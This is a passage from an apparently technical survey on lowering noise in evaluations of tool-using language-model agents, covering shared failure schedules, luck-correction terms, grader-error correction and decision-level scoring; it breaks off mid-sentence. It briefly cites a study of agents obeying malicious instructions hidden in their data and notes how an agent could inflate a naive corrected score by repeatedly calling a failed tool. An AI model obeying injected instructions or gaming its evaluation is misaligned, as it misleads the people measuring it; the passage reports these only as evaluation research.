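The list of inputs to g is called the event's key, and Buffalo and colleagues give rules for choosing it. The key has to be specific enough, because without the repeat number, a call that failed once would fail on every retry. It should also leave out anything that depends on what the agent happened to do earlier. Including the total number of calls so far, for example, would bring back the problem with the shared seed.

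Objects created during the run need stable names too. If a system numbers support tickets in order of creation, ticket 5 may belong to different customers in two runs. A name such as "first ticket for customer 17" avoids this.

Whether two calls should share a key sometimes has no single right answer. Suppose A finds a customer's address with a search tool and B finds it with a direct lookup. The two calls should share a key if failures happen in the database behind both tools, but should have separate keys if failures happen in the tools themselves. Buffalo and colleagues argue that software cannot make this decision, because it depends on what the researcher means by holding everything else equal.

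They also suggest testing the matching by adding a step that uses random numbers but should have no effect. For tool-using agents, an evaluator could run a scripted agent twice and add a harmless extra call the second time. If any other event changes, the matching is faulty. Passing the test does not prove the matching is right everywhere.

### Measured gains

How much matching helps depends on how much of the luck the seed controls. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, studied a case where the seed controls nearly all of it. In a simulated economy of 100 households, a government learns by trial and error how to set taxes. Sharma compared governments that could pay a basic income with governments that could not, using the same 22 seeds for both. The seed determined the starting conditions, the random events and the randomness in the learning.

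Results with the same seed had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99, depending on the government's goal and the outcome measured. When the goal combined output with equality, basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 95% interval from matched differences was 0.027 to 0.052. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave an interval that included zero. If both versions have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, matched runs are worth

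1/(1 − ρ)

times as many independent ones. At ρ = 0.25, as in the unreliable-tool example, the factor is 1.33. At ρ = 0.96, it is 25.

Language-model agents are unlikely to reach correlations like Sharma's, because seeding the environment doesn't control the model. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, September 2026) is a better guide. Sakib built a simulated back office with customers, orders and support tickets, which an agent manages through 13 tools. In the main setting, a quarter of the eligible tool calls go wrong. A call may fail once, hit a rate limit, stay unavailable for the rest of the run, or return outdated data or an incomplete list.

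Sakib's keys consist of the tool, the resource and the repeat number. They omit the wording of a request, so an agent cannot get a new random number by rephrasing it. A schedule is a set of random numbers for all possible events. Two agents with the same schedule can still have different experiences, because an agent that changes a record may later receive an outdated copy of it, which cannot happen to an agent that never changed the record.

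To measure how much of the variance the schedule explains, Sakib ran a small language model eight times under each of eight schedules on 16 tasks. The variance of a result splits into two parts:

Var(R) = E + P

E is the variance of the average result across schedules. P is the variance between runs under the same schedule, which comes from the agent's own choices and how they interact with the failures. The difference between two runs has variance 2(E + P) with separate schedules and 2P with a shared one, so sharing a schedule removes a fraction E/(E + P) of the variance. Sakib calls this fraction the luck share.

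The luck share was between 0.33 and 0.38 before training. With shared schedules, an evaluator comparing two similar agents in this environment would therefore need about a third fewer runs. After training, the share was between 0.44 and 0.53, perhaps because the model made fewer mistakes of its own. But Sakib set the failure rate to make luck matter, and about three-quarters of runs had at least one failure. The reduction in runs would be smaller with more reliable tools.

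An evaluator should share each schedule between the agents but draw new schedules for further runs of the same agent. Runs under the same schedule all depend on the same luck, so with a luck share of 0.35, eight of them estimate an agent's average only about as well as 2.3 independent runs. In the final tests, Sakib used four schedules for each of 200 tasks and gave every trained model the same ones.

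### Sharing events during training

Sakib's main question was whether sharing schedules also helps train agents. This is a separate problem because training compares results and then uses them to change the model.

In group-relative reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, then adjusts the model to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If tools fail at random, the program may reinforce an attempt that was merely lucky. Giving the whole group the same schedule of tool failures makes the comparison fairer, but it does not always make the adjustment less noisy.

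Sakib gives a simple counterexample. A model chooses between a right and a wrong action with equal probability, eight times per group. The grader marks every wrong action as a failure, but it also marks a right action as a failure 10% of the time.

| | Separate grading errors | Shared grading errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the difference between two rewards | 0.495 | 0.450 |
| Variance of the training update | 0.0026 | 0.0058 |

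Sharing the errors lowers the variance of the reward differences by 9% but more than doubles the variance of the update. With separate errors, a group usually loses at most one success, and its update hardly changes. With shared errors, one group in ten loses all of its successes, so every attempt in it has a reward of zero and the group produces no update. The other nine produce the full update.

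For grading errors like these, Sakib proves exactly when sharing lowers the variance of the update. It does so if

E‖g‖² < (1/G²) · E[Σ rᵢ · ‖Sᵢ − S̄‖²]

Here g is the update without grading errors, G is the number of attempts, and rᵢ is 1 if attempt i truly succeeded and 0 if not. Sᵢ is the change to the model that would make attempt i more likely, and S̄ is the group's average of these changes. The right-hand side is large when successful attempts would change the model in many different directions. The condition fails in the counterexample because every success there is the same action.

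Groups where all attempts succeed show the opposite effect. The right update is zero, since no attempt was better than any other. With separate errors, there is a 57% chance that the grader marks some but not all of eight correct attempts wrong, and the training program then treats those attempts as worse than the rest. With shared errors, this cannot happen. In the training runs, it happened in 55.8% of such groups with separate errors and in none with shared errors.

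Sakib measured the updates of a real model at eight points in training. Sharing chance events lowered the variance of the updates every time, by 21% to 30% for grading errors and 40% to 63% for tool failures. These percentages have no margins of error, and the eight points come from only two training runs.

Evidence that the models learned better is weaker. Sakib trained three pairs of models with tool failures. By the end of training, the models with shared schedules completed 66.8% of tasks, compared with 61.8% for the others, and did better in every pair. But they did not meet the standard Sakib had set in advance, which required the average success rate over the whole of training to improve in every pair. In one pair, it fell very slightly. With grading errors instead of tool failures, there was no clear difference.

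One reason may be that a shared schedule can make a task impossible, or easy, for the whole group. With tool failures, over half of the groups with a shared schedule had identical rewards for all eight attempts, compared with about 13% of the others. The model learns nothing from such groups. In an evaluation, two agents that both fail simply tie, which causes no comparable problem.

### Live websites and hosted models

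An evaluator can give every agent the same chance events only by controlling those events, and nobody can make a live website repeat yesterday's prices, search results and outages. Recording the site's responses helps only if later agents make the same requests, because the recording contains no responses for pages that weren't opened when it was made. SaaS-Bench avoids this problem by running its own copies of the software. An evaluator who needs the live site can at least run the agents at the same time, so that a long outage affects them all.

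Simulated users are difficult to match across agents because their replies depend on what the agent says, even when the evaluator fixes their instructions. In MM-ToolSandBox, a second grader checked whether the simulated user had behaved sensibly. Across 18 sets of runs, the user's success rate and the agent's correlated at 0.81. Ma and colleagues think this is largely because confused agents confuse the user.

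A badly behaved user is therefore not purely bad luck, and leaving out runs where the user failed can bias a comparison. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 both had a success rate of 41.5% over all tasks. When Ma and colleagues left out the tasks where the user had failed, GPT-5.4 rose to 45.8% and Kimi K2.6 stayed at about 41%. The comparison over all tasks is safer, because each agent may have caused some of the user's failures.

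The model's own randomness is the hardest to share between agents. Most evaluators reach a model through a company's servers, and Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka note that the company can change the software, the load or the routing at any time without changing the model's name. If one agent runs on Monday and the other on Tuesday, such a change can look like a difference between the agents, and more runs on the same days would not reveal it. Alternating runs between the agents would reduce this risk. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that a larger model did better than a smaller one, but they had run the smaller one a day earlier, so they did not fully avoid the risk themselves.

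Running the model locally with a fixed seed would not help much either, because once two runs diverge, the same random number picks a word from a different list of options. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs tend to diverge near the start.

A report that two agents "used the same seed" can therefore mean several things. The seed may have controlled the tool failures, the model's choice of words, or both. The company's servers may also have added randomness that no seed controls. Zhang asks evaluators to state which of these they held fixed.

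## Luck corrections for tool-using agents

Giving two agents the same tool failures makes a comparison between them fairer, but it does not make either agent's own score less noisy. Correction terms reduce that noise, and they also work when the agents meet different failures. To use them, the evaluator has to know how likely each failure was and roughly how much it mattered.

### Correcting the unreliable tool

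In the earlier example, a tool works with probability 0.8, and an agent completes its task with probability 0.9 if the tool works and 0.4 if it doesn't. Before the tool responds, the agent's chance of completing the task is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the tool works, this chance rises to 0.9, so the correction term is 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. If the tool fails, it drops to 0.4, so the correction term is 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4.

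| Tool | Task | Probability | Outcome | Correction | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Completed | 72% | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Works | Not completed | 8% | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Fails | Completed | 8% | 1 | +0.4 | 1.4 |
| Fails | Not completed | 12% | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 |

A score of 1.4 is acceptable, even though the agent either completes the task or doesn't, because only the average matters, and it is 0.8 whether or not the tool worked. The variance falls from 0.16 to 0.12, so an evaluator needs 185 runs instead of 246 to estimate the agent's success rate to within ±5 percentage points.

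The next table shows what happens if the evaluator gets the values or the chance law wrong.

| Evaluator's assumptions | Average score | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Everything right | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Values swapped (0.4 if the tool works, 0.9 if it fails) | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Values right, but the tool supposedly works 90% of the time | 0.85 | 0.12 |

With the values swapped, the evaluator adds 0.1 after good luck and subtracts 0.4 after bad luck. This exaggerates the luck but leaves the average alone. In general, if the evaluator believes that a working tool raises the chance of success by d, the variance is

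0.12 + 0.16 × (0.5 − d)²

The correction reduces the noise for any d between 0 and 1, so a rough guess is good enough if it has the right sign.

In the last row, the evaluator thinks the run was worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85 before the tool responded, and the corrections shift the average score to that value. The variance is as low as with the right probability, so the mistake can't be detected from the scores. Wrong probabilities for the tool's responses bias the average score, whereas inaccurate value estimates only make the scores less precise. The bias may still cancel when two agents are compared, because if each calls the tool once and the evaluator uses the same values for both, both average scores are 0.05 too high.

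Correcting scores for luck is never worse than sharing the tool state, provided the correction uses the right values for each agent. The table repeats the four versions of agent B from the earlier comparison and adds the variance of the difference between corrected scores.

| B's chance of success if the tool works / fails | Separate states | Same state | Separate states, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
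| 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 / 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

Sharing cancels only the luck that affects both agents equally. Its advantage is that the evaluator needs neither values nor probabilities.

### Who knows how often tools fail?

Evaluators know the probabilities of tool failures when their own software causes them. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program, MCP-Injector, which intercepts an agent's tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to software. Random draws determine whether a call returns an error, a late response, no response or altered content, and the program logs every fault. Because the evaluator sets the probabilities, they could calculate a correction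 term for each draw.

All the draws come from one seeded sequence, which would spoil a matched comparison, but correction terms don't need the faults to match.

Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source MCP projects. The threads show how often people report each kind of fault, not how often it occurs, and people are more likely to report a fault that persists. In the resulting mix, 91% of faults are permanent. Two open-weight models averaged 3.23 out of 10 for task completion with faults switched on and 8.08 without them. A luck-adjusted score would be unbiased for this environment, but the correction could not show how the same agent would do with real tools that fail at other rates.

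No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs with faults switched on. In at least 17 of those 55, this was because the agent never called a tool. Leaving out the 55 runs increases the measured drop in the score from 60% to 67%, but it also selects runs partly by what the agent chose to do. An evaluator who uses correction terms can keep all the runs. If a run has no tool call, its score doesn't change, because there is no tool failure to correct for.

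On the live web, nobody knows the probability that a page will time out or that a search will miss the best result. Estimating it from the runs being evaluated doesn't help. If the tool failed in 30% of those runs and the evaluator uses 30% as the failure probability, the corrections add up to exactly zero, and the adjusted average equals the raw one.

The estimate has to come from other calls. Suppose the evaluator makes N separate test calls to the unreliable tool to measure its failure rate, then scores n runs. The variance of the adjusted average is

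0.12/n + 0.04/N

With 100 runs and 100 test calls, the corrected average has the same variance as the raw average. With 2,000 test calls, the correction regains nearly all of its benefit. Test calls take little compute because they don't run the language model, but they must reflect the conditions during the runs. Testing the tool on a quiet Sunday and running the agents on Monday morning could produce the same kind of error as the 90% assumption.

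### A record of the moment before each event

In poker, it is obvious what happened before a card was dealt. For a tool-using agent, the evaluator needs a log entry for the moment between the agent's call and the tool's response. According to Li and colleagues, who developed AV-AIVAT, the entry should record the probability of each possible event given everything up to that moment, and whether the evaluator had already decided to apply a correction.

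The history matters because many faults persist. Suppose the unreliable tool stays down for the rest of the run after it fails, and an agent tries it three times. The second and third failures were certain, so their correction terms are zero. An evaluator who treated them as fresh 20% risks would add 0.4 three times instead of once. This would raise the agent's average from 0.80 to 0.96, and an agent could improve its score by repeatedly calling a failed tool.

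The evaluator also has to know what else could have happened. It can average over a fault injector's short list of possible faults, but not over every page of results a web search could return, because there are too many to list. It may still be able to sample them.

### Values for half-finished runs

Evaluators of poker programs can get values from self-play. For tool-using agents, the nearest equivalent is a model that predicts from a partial run whether the agent will succeed. *EarlyEval* (2026) trains such predictors, built from many small decision trees, and tests them on agents whose runs were not in the training data. It aims to save money by stopping a run once the result looks clear. Stopping early cut the agents' steps by 13% to 26% on three benchmarks of software and tool-use tasks.

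When an evaluator stops a run early and uses a prediction in place of the outcome, any systematic error in the predictions biases the score. The same predictor would be safer as a value function, where its errors only add noise. But that use requires more of the predictor, since calculating a correction term takes a prediction for the event that happened and for each event that could have happened instead. A predictor may reliably identify runs that are going badly and still give poor estimates of how much one failed call changed the expected outcome.

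Small errors also add up over a long run. Li and colleagues prove that if no value is wrong by more than Δ and a run has at most K corrections, the adjusted score differs by at most 2KΔ from the score with perfect values. This is the worst case, and errors in different corrections usually partly cancel. But suppose a run has 50 independent tool calls, each with a 20% chance of failing, and the evaluator overestimates the effect of every failure by 0.1. This adds 0.16 × 0.1² = 0.0016 to the variance for each call, or 0.08 in total. The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome is at most 0.25, so these errors could undo most of the gain. Correcting only for the most important tools would reduce this added variance, as long as the evaluator chooses them beforehand.

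Correction terms work even when repeated runs differ. In a test for *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), researchers sent a hosted model the same request 50 times with the same seed. The model had to write a program describing how a small environment works, and it got this exactly right 18 times. This variation is ordinary noise if the chance of a correct program stays the same. If the provider changes the model halfway through an evaluation, each correction still averages zero, but the final score mixes the performance of two agents.

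### The model's own choices

AIVAT also corrects for the random choices of a player whose policy the evaluator knows. For a tool-using agent, this would remove the luck of picking the better tool. The evaluator would need the probability of each possible action, but many providers don't reveal the probabilities of the words their models write.

Word probabilities alone would not be enough to find the probability of a tool call, because a model can phrase the same call in several ways and reach it by many lines of reasoning. The evaluator would have to add up the probabilities of every combination of reasoning and phrasing that leads to the call. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) consider it intractable to compute the full distribution over a model's reasoning.

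If the evaluator corrects only for the final action, given the reasoning that came before it, there may be little luck left to remove. Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose a tool that works 90% of the time or one that works 60% of the time. The choice adds 0.25 × 0.3² = 0.0225 to the variance of its results. If the agent is 98% likely to call one of them by the time it has finished reasoning, the final step accounts for only 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.3² = 0.0018, or 8% of that variance. The other 92% comes from luck in how the reasoning went.

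Several experiments suggest that models often settle on a choice early. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning after first reaching the answer they eventually gave. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) studied agents that sometimes obeyed malicious instructions hidden in their data, and found that the first 70% of the reasoning accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in their actions.

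In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict whether a model would call a tool from its internal activity before it had written anything, in some cases even before the first word of reasoning. That activity depends on the model's input and not on random word choices, so a decision that is already certain at that point involves no luck for an evaluator to correct.

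None of these papers tested a luck correction, but it is fairly safe to infer that correcting the final action alone would remove little noise.

The evaluator could instead treat the reasoning and the action as a single random event, by having the model reply many times from the point just before the reasoning and counting how often it chooses each action. With 20 extra replies per decision, a run of 100 steps would need 2,000 extra replies. Spending the same money on about 20 more complete runs would often be better.

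### How much noise corrections might remove

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full AIVAT-style test of tool-using agents. Li and colleagues think their method can work wherever an evaluator can verify the probabilities of chance events, but all their evidence comes from poker.

The closest work is on training: in *Variance-Optimal Control Variates for Learning with Black-Box Feedback*, Zhao, Zhang and Wang (2026) study a model that learns which tool servers an agent may use, with the agent's success or failure as the only feedback. They know the model's choice probabilities because they are training it. As in AIVAT, a correction based on those probabilities is unbiased whatever values it uses. But the best values for training differ from the best values for scoring. Each training update sums the effects of several choices on the same parameters, and Zhao and colleagues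 show that even perfectly accurate values can leave noise in that sum that other values would remove.

Sakib's luck share of 33% to 38% before training gives a rough idea of the possible gain. If perfect corrections removed only that share of the variance, the variance ratio would be 1.5 to 1.6. They could remove somewhat more, because they account for what the agent had done before each failure. Even with Sakib's deliberately unreliable tools, the ratio would be far below the median of 54 for language models at poker.

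### Drawing a tool's response again

If the evaluator doesn't know the chance law but can repeat a request, it can sample the responses the agent might have received. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, give a formula that fits this case:

score = v − τ(x, z) + (1/M) · Σ τ(x, zⱼ)

Here x is the situation before the response, z is the response the agent received, and z₁ to z_M are further responses to the same request. The function τ predicts the outcome after a given response. The evaluator subtracts the prediction for z and adds the average prediction for z₁ to z_M.

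All the responses must come from the same distribution, and the evaluator must not fit τ to the run it is scoring. Under these conditions, the correction averages to zero even if the predictions are poor. For the unreliable tool with accurate predictions, the variance is 0.12 + 0.04/M, where M is the number of extra responses. One extra response does not reduce the variance, but ten reduce it to 0.124.

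Redrawing tool responses suits searches and database queries, but not payments or emails, where every repetition has real consequences. It also misses luck that all the responses share. If a site is down all afternoon, every repeated request fails too, so the correction is zero.

Dong and colleagues tested their formula on mathematics and science questions rather than tool use. Their z consists of two solutions by other models and the evaluated model's judgment of which is better. They report more precise accuracy estimates and more reliable rankings on three benchmarks. One benchmark had only 30 problems, too few to fit τ, so they used an existing language model to predict the chance of a correct answer.

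The method gains precision only if z contains information about the outcome that the question does not. Dong and colleagues argue that it does, because the same model compares the solutions and answers the question. But if the model does these in separate sessions, its luck in one should not affect the other, so it is not obvious where the extra information comes from. It is easier to see why a tool's response would contain such information, since the agent reads it and acts on it.

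### Adjusting for facts fixed before the run

Some of the noise in an agent's score comes from which tasks it happened to get. Regression adjustment reduces this noise with a fact x that the evaluator knows before the run, such as the share of earlier agents that solved the task:

adjusted score = v − θ(x − E[x])

This is the control variate from the first section, with θ in place of c.

Suppose an evaluator can run only 100 of a benchmark's 500 tasks. Earlier agents solved 60% of the full set on average but 65% of the chosen 100, so the sample is slightly easier than the full set. If a new agent solves 70% of the sample and the coefficient θ is 0.8, its adjusted score is 70 − 0.8 × (65 − 60) = 66%. An agent that attempts all 500 tasks gets no adjustment, because the sample average equals the full average. If two agents attempt the same 100 tasks, both get the same adjustment, so the difference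 between their scores doesn't change.

The agent must not be able to influence x. The number of failed tool calls, for example, may correlate well with the outcome, but it also depends on how many calls the agent makes. Zhang similarly warns about evaluating only the runs where the agent chose to retrieve a skill, since that choice is part of the behaviour under test.

Companies use this method, under the name CUPED, to compare versions of a website. *Ensuring Trustworthy Online A/B Testing* (2026) derives the best θ for that setting, and *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) also covers a variant where x is a machine-learning prediction. Both papers study online experiments, not language-model agents. Wang and colleagues' work is closer to such agents, since their method for self-improving programs also used predictions as a control variate.

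### Combining a few expert grades with many cheap ones

Sometimes the runs are affordable but expert grading is not. Prediction-powered inference combines a language model's grades for many runs with expert grades for a few:

estimate = (1/N) · Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) · Σ [Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)]

The first part of the estimate is the language model's average grade f over N runs. The second part is the average difference between the expert's grade Y and the language model's grade over n other runs. This second part removes the language model's bias as long as both groups of runs come from the same distribution and nobody trained the language model on them. A refined version multiplies the language model's contribution by a constant, so that its grades get little weight if they are unreliable.

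Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested this on 568 recorded conversations between users and AI agents. Experts had graded 52.5% of the conversations as risky, while a language model had graded about 65.5% as risky. Merad and colleagues repeatedly hid all but 100 of the expert grades and estimated the true rate from those 100 and the language model's grades. The resulting intervals were 16% to 20% narrower than those from the 100 expert grades alone, about as narrow as 143 to 157 expert grades would give. The language model's grades alone gave a narrow interval around the wrong rate.

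This reduces the cost of grading, but does nothing about the luck within each run.

The same-distribution assumption often fails when an evaluator measures a language model's grading errors once and reuses the result for every agent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three language models used to grade web agents' runs. The graders recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest, though length alone may not be the cause.

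The usual correction is

(p + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

where p is the share of runs the grader passes, s is the share of real successes it recognises, and t is the share of real failures it recognises. Suppose the evaluator measured s = 0.85 and t = 0.9 on short runs. A new agent succeeds 60% of the time but produces long runs, for which s is only 0.5. The grader passes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34% of them, and the correction turns this into 0.24/0.75 = 32%, about half the true rate.

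Ameur and colleagues recommend that experts check a random sample of each agent's own runs. If φ is the probability of checking a run and m is its predicted grade, the run's score is

m + (R/φ) · (Y − m)

where R is 1 if an expert checked the run and 0 if not. Suppose the prediction is 0.9, the run actually failed, and experts check one run in ten. The score is 0.9 without a check and 0.9 − 0.9/0.1 = −8.1 with one. The average is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 8.1 = 0, which is correct.

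The evaluator sets the probabilities for the random checks, so they are always known, even for runs on the live web. As with AIVAT, bad predictions add noise but not bias. In a partly synthetic test with four agents, reusing one set of error rates gave errors of up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. With random checks, the largest bias was below 0.3 points.

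### Reusing another agent's runs

The formula for random checks is an example of a doubly robust estimate, so called because it is right on average if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. Evaluators can also use one to estimate a new agent's performance from expert grades of an older agent's work. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, write this version as

(1/N) · Σ g(x̃ⱼ, ỹⱼ) + (1/n) · Σ [π(yᵢ | xᵢ)/π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ)] · [Yᵢ − g(xᵢ, yᵢ)]

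The first sum averages the predicted grades g of N replies ỹⱼ by the new model. The second sum uses n expert-graded replies yᵢ by the old model. It weights the prediction error for each reply by π/π₀, the reply's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one.

The old model must have had some chance of giving every reply the new one might give. Zhang adds that, for tool-using agents, estimates about individual steps require a log of everything that affected both the agent's choices and the results.

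These weights become useless for long replies, because each one is the product of the probability ratios for all the words. If the new model gives every word 1% less probability than the old one, the weight for a 1,000-word reply is about 0.00004. If it gives every word 1% more, the weight is about 21,000. Bowling and colleagues had already found that ordinary reweighting failed in poker, where a hand has only a few decisions. Evaluators also often can't see the probabilities.

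Xiang and colleagues replace the ratios with weights based on meaning. They represent each reply as a list of numbers, with similar lists for replies that have similar meanings, then weight the old model's replies to resemble the new model's as closely as possible. With enough data, the estimate approaches the right answer if either the weighted replies match the new model's or the predictions are accurate. The method was more accurate than the alternatives in their tests on synthetic data and language-model evaluations, but those tests used replies to prompts, not long runs with tools. It saves expert grading, but the new model must still be run to produce replies.

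*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) aims to evaluate the new agent without running it in the real environment. It trains a model of the environment on other agents' logs and lets the new agent act in that simulation, which removes the need for probability ratios. But the probabilities of chance events then come from the simulation. If its tools fail less often than the real ones, the agent's score will be too high, and adding more simulated runs won't correct it.

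## Scoring single decisions by expected value

An evaluator can estimate an agent's average result precisely and still not know whether a particular decision was good. In the small poker game, Ann scored exactly 1/3 of a chip on every hand, whether she bluffed or checked, because AIVAT had averaged over her choices. If the correction covers only the cards and the opponent, the score still reflects the agent's choices, but it combines the effects of all the decisions in a run. To grade one decision, the evaluator has to compare it with the other actions the agent could have taken then.

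### The loss from a decision

Let h be everything the agent knew when it made the decision, and let Q(h, a) be the expected outcome if it takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The loss from choosing a is

loss(h, a) = max Q(h, b) − Q(h, a)

where the maximum is over all the available actions b. In the data-export example, the first tool works 90% of the time and the second 60%. Calling the first tool has a loss of 0 and calling the second has a loss of 0.3, whichever tool happened to work that day.

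Write V*(h) for the best expected outcome available from h. Each loss is V*(h) minus the average of V* after the chosen action. When the losses of a whole run are added together, the values in between cancel on average, as they did in the advantage sum, which leaves

V*(start) − E[v] = E[Σ loss(hₜ, aₜ)]

The gap between an agent and the best possible policy is therefore the sum of the agent's average losses. *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) uses the same identity with costs in place of outcomes.

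They also give an example small enough to check by hand, in which a support agent helps customers who can't send picture messages. Of eight past customers, six had roaming switched off while abroad, four had airplane mode on, and four had their network set to 2G only. Asking about travel and checking airplane mode each take one turn of conversation, and checking the network takes two. Each check also fixes the fault it finds, and the conversation ends when no faults remain.

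The best order is travel, airplane mode, network, which takes 21 turns over the eight customers. The worst order leaves travel until last and takes 30. If an agent follows the worst order, its losses add up to 9/8, or about 1.1, turns per customer.

### Hindsight and what the agent knew

Suppose the next customer's only problem is the network setting. The order that is best on average takes four turns here, while checking the network first would have taken two. A judge who knows the problem would count the two extra turns against the agent, although nobody could have chosen a better order without that knowledge.

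To state the difference in general, let s stand for the facts hidden from the agent, and P(s | h) for their probability given what the agent knew. The two standards of comparison are

- **Available information:** max over a of Σ P(s | h) · Q(s, a)
- **Hindsight:** Σ P(s | h) · [max over a of Q(s, a)]

The hindsight standard uses the best action separately for each possible s, so it is never lower than the other standard. The difference between them is what knowing s would have been worth, and hindsight scoring counts it as the agent's mistake.

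The loss from not seeing the hidden state can be much larger than the loss from real mistakes. Vatsa and Eiers simulated a coding task where they knew every probability and cost. A controller that could see the hidden state took 18.8 minutes on average, the best policy without that information took 29.9, and a language model making its own choices took 32.2 to 33.0. The model therefore took 13 to 14 minutes longer than the hidden-state controller, but only 2 to 3 of those minutes were avoidable. When Vatsa and Eiers asked a model to estimate the probabilities and gave its estimates to a solver, the solver decided as well as it did with the true ones. This suggests that the avoidable delay came more from how the model chose its actions than from errors in its estimates.

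Poker players face a harder version of the problem, because the probability of the hidden facts depends on how the opponent plays. In Billings and Kan's hand between Alfred and Betty, Betty has a seven and a six and calls 2 small bets to win a pot of 12. DIVAT values this call with both players' cards face up:

4/44 × 12 − 40/44 × 2 = −0.73

But Betty doesn't know that Alfred has a pair of kings. If he were bluffing, a six or a seven would also win for her, giving her ten winning cards instead of four and making the call worth +1.18. Ignoring later betting, the call is right if she thinks there is at least a 38% chance that he is bluffing. DIVAT's penalty of 0.73 for the call therefore relies on hindsight. Grading the call on what Betty knew would require an estimate of how often Alfred bluffs.

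*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) presents a test in which an evaluator can compute a fair standard. An agent manages an importer's stock for 26 weeks and sees only noisy signs of six hidden processes that change over time, such as port congestion and the health of a supplier. The reference policy uses only the same signs to calculate the probability of each hidden state. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and takes the cheapest action from a short list. An agent scores 1 if it matches this policy's cost and 0 if it matches the cost of a simple ordering rule that ignores the signs.

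Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each played 50 episodes. Each recognised 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week, but their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. Two models did worse than the rule that ignores the signs. Those two also ran out of stock least often in the weeks when they had recognised a problem, so an evaluator who counted only those stockouts would have rated them best. They seem to have paid too much to avoid shortages, for example by flying goods in at $15 a unit instead of shipping them for $4.

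Some of the gap between the models and the reference policy may come from worse beliefs, because the policy has the exact probabilities of every change, while the models get only a description in words. Deb and Krishnan therefore go slightly too far when they argue that, because both have the same information, a low score reflects poor action rather than poor beliefs.

### Restarting from a saved state

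If an evaluator can save and restore the state of an environment, they can estimate the value of each action available at a decision. They restore the state from just before the decision, make the agent take one of the actions, and let the run finish. They repeat this many times for each action and compare the average results. Backgammon players' rollouts work the same way.

The cost is high because each restart only produces one noisy outcome. Suppose the agent succeeds 70% of the time after one action and 60% after another. To estimate the difference to within ±0.1 at 95% confidence, the evaluator needs

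n = 1.96² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 173

restarts for each action, or 346 for the decision. Even then, the interval would include zero about half the time, because the margin is as large as the difference. An 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 350 restarts per action. Grading all 50 decisions in a run at the lower precision would take 17,300 restarts, which is as much work as 8,650 complete runs if the decisions are evenly spaced.

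Using the same later chance events after both actions somewhat reduces the number of restarts needed. If the paired outcomes then have a correlation of 0.25, as in the unreliable-tool example, 130 restarts per action are enough.

Comparing many actions tends to exaggerate the loss from the chosen one. Suppose five actions all succeed 70% of the time, and the evaluator restarts each 173 times. The highest of the five averages will typically be about 74%, so a good choice will appear to lose about 4 percentage points. The evaluator can avoid this bias by picking the best action with one set of restarts and measuring its value with a new set.

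Restarting from a saved state can also make the score depend on facts the agent couldn't have known. Suppose the better export tool went down a minute before the agent called it, and nothing the agent had seen indicated this. If the saved state includes the outage, the better tool fails in every restart and the worse one works in 60% of them. The evaluator would conclude that the right decision had a loss of 0.6, and more restarts would make that conclusion look more certain. To grade the decision on what the agent knew, the evaluator has to redraw the hidden facts for each restart from the possibilities consistent with what the agent had seen. In a poker hand, this means dealing the opponent new cards, weighted by how likely the opponent was to make the same bets with those cards.

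### Whose policy finishes the run

After the restart, some policy has to make the remaining decisions, and the grade depends on which policy is used. Suppose a coding agent can either run its tests or submit its work immediately, but it often misreads test results and breaks working code.

| Next step | Success if the agent finishes | Success if the best policy finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 60% | 90% |
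| Submit at once | 70% | 70% |

Running the tests loses 10 percentage points if the agent finishes its own runs, but submitting at once loses 20 if the best policy finishes them. The middle column shows what this agent should do, given its weaknesses. The definition of loss above uses the last column, and only those losses add up to the agent's total shortfall. For most realistic tasks nobody has the best policy, so an evaluator would have to use the strongest available agent and report which one it was.

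Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, use restarts to train a language model that answers questions by searching and reading documents. They restore the tools to their state before a decision, then run the action the model chose and an alternative. The same frozen copy of the model finishes both runs. A run scores 1 if both the answer and the supporting evidence are completely right, and 0 otherwise. The credit for an action is

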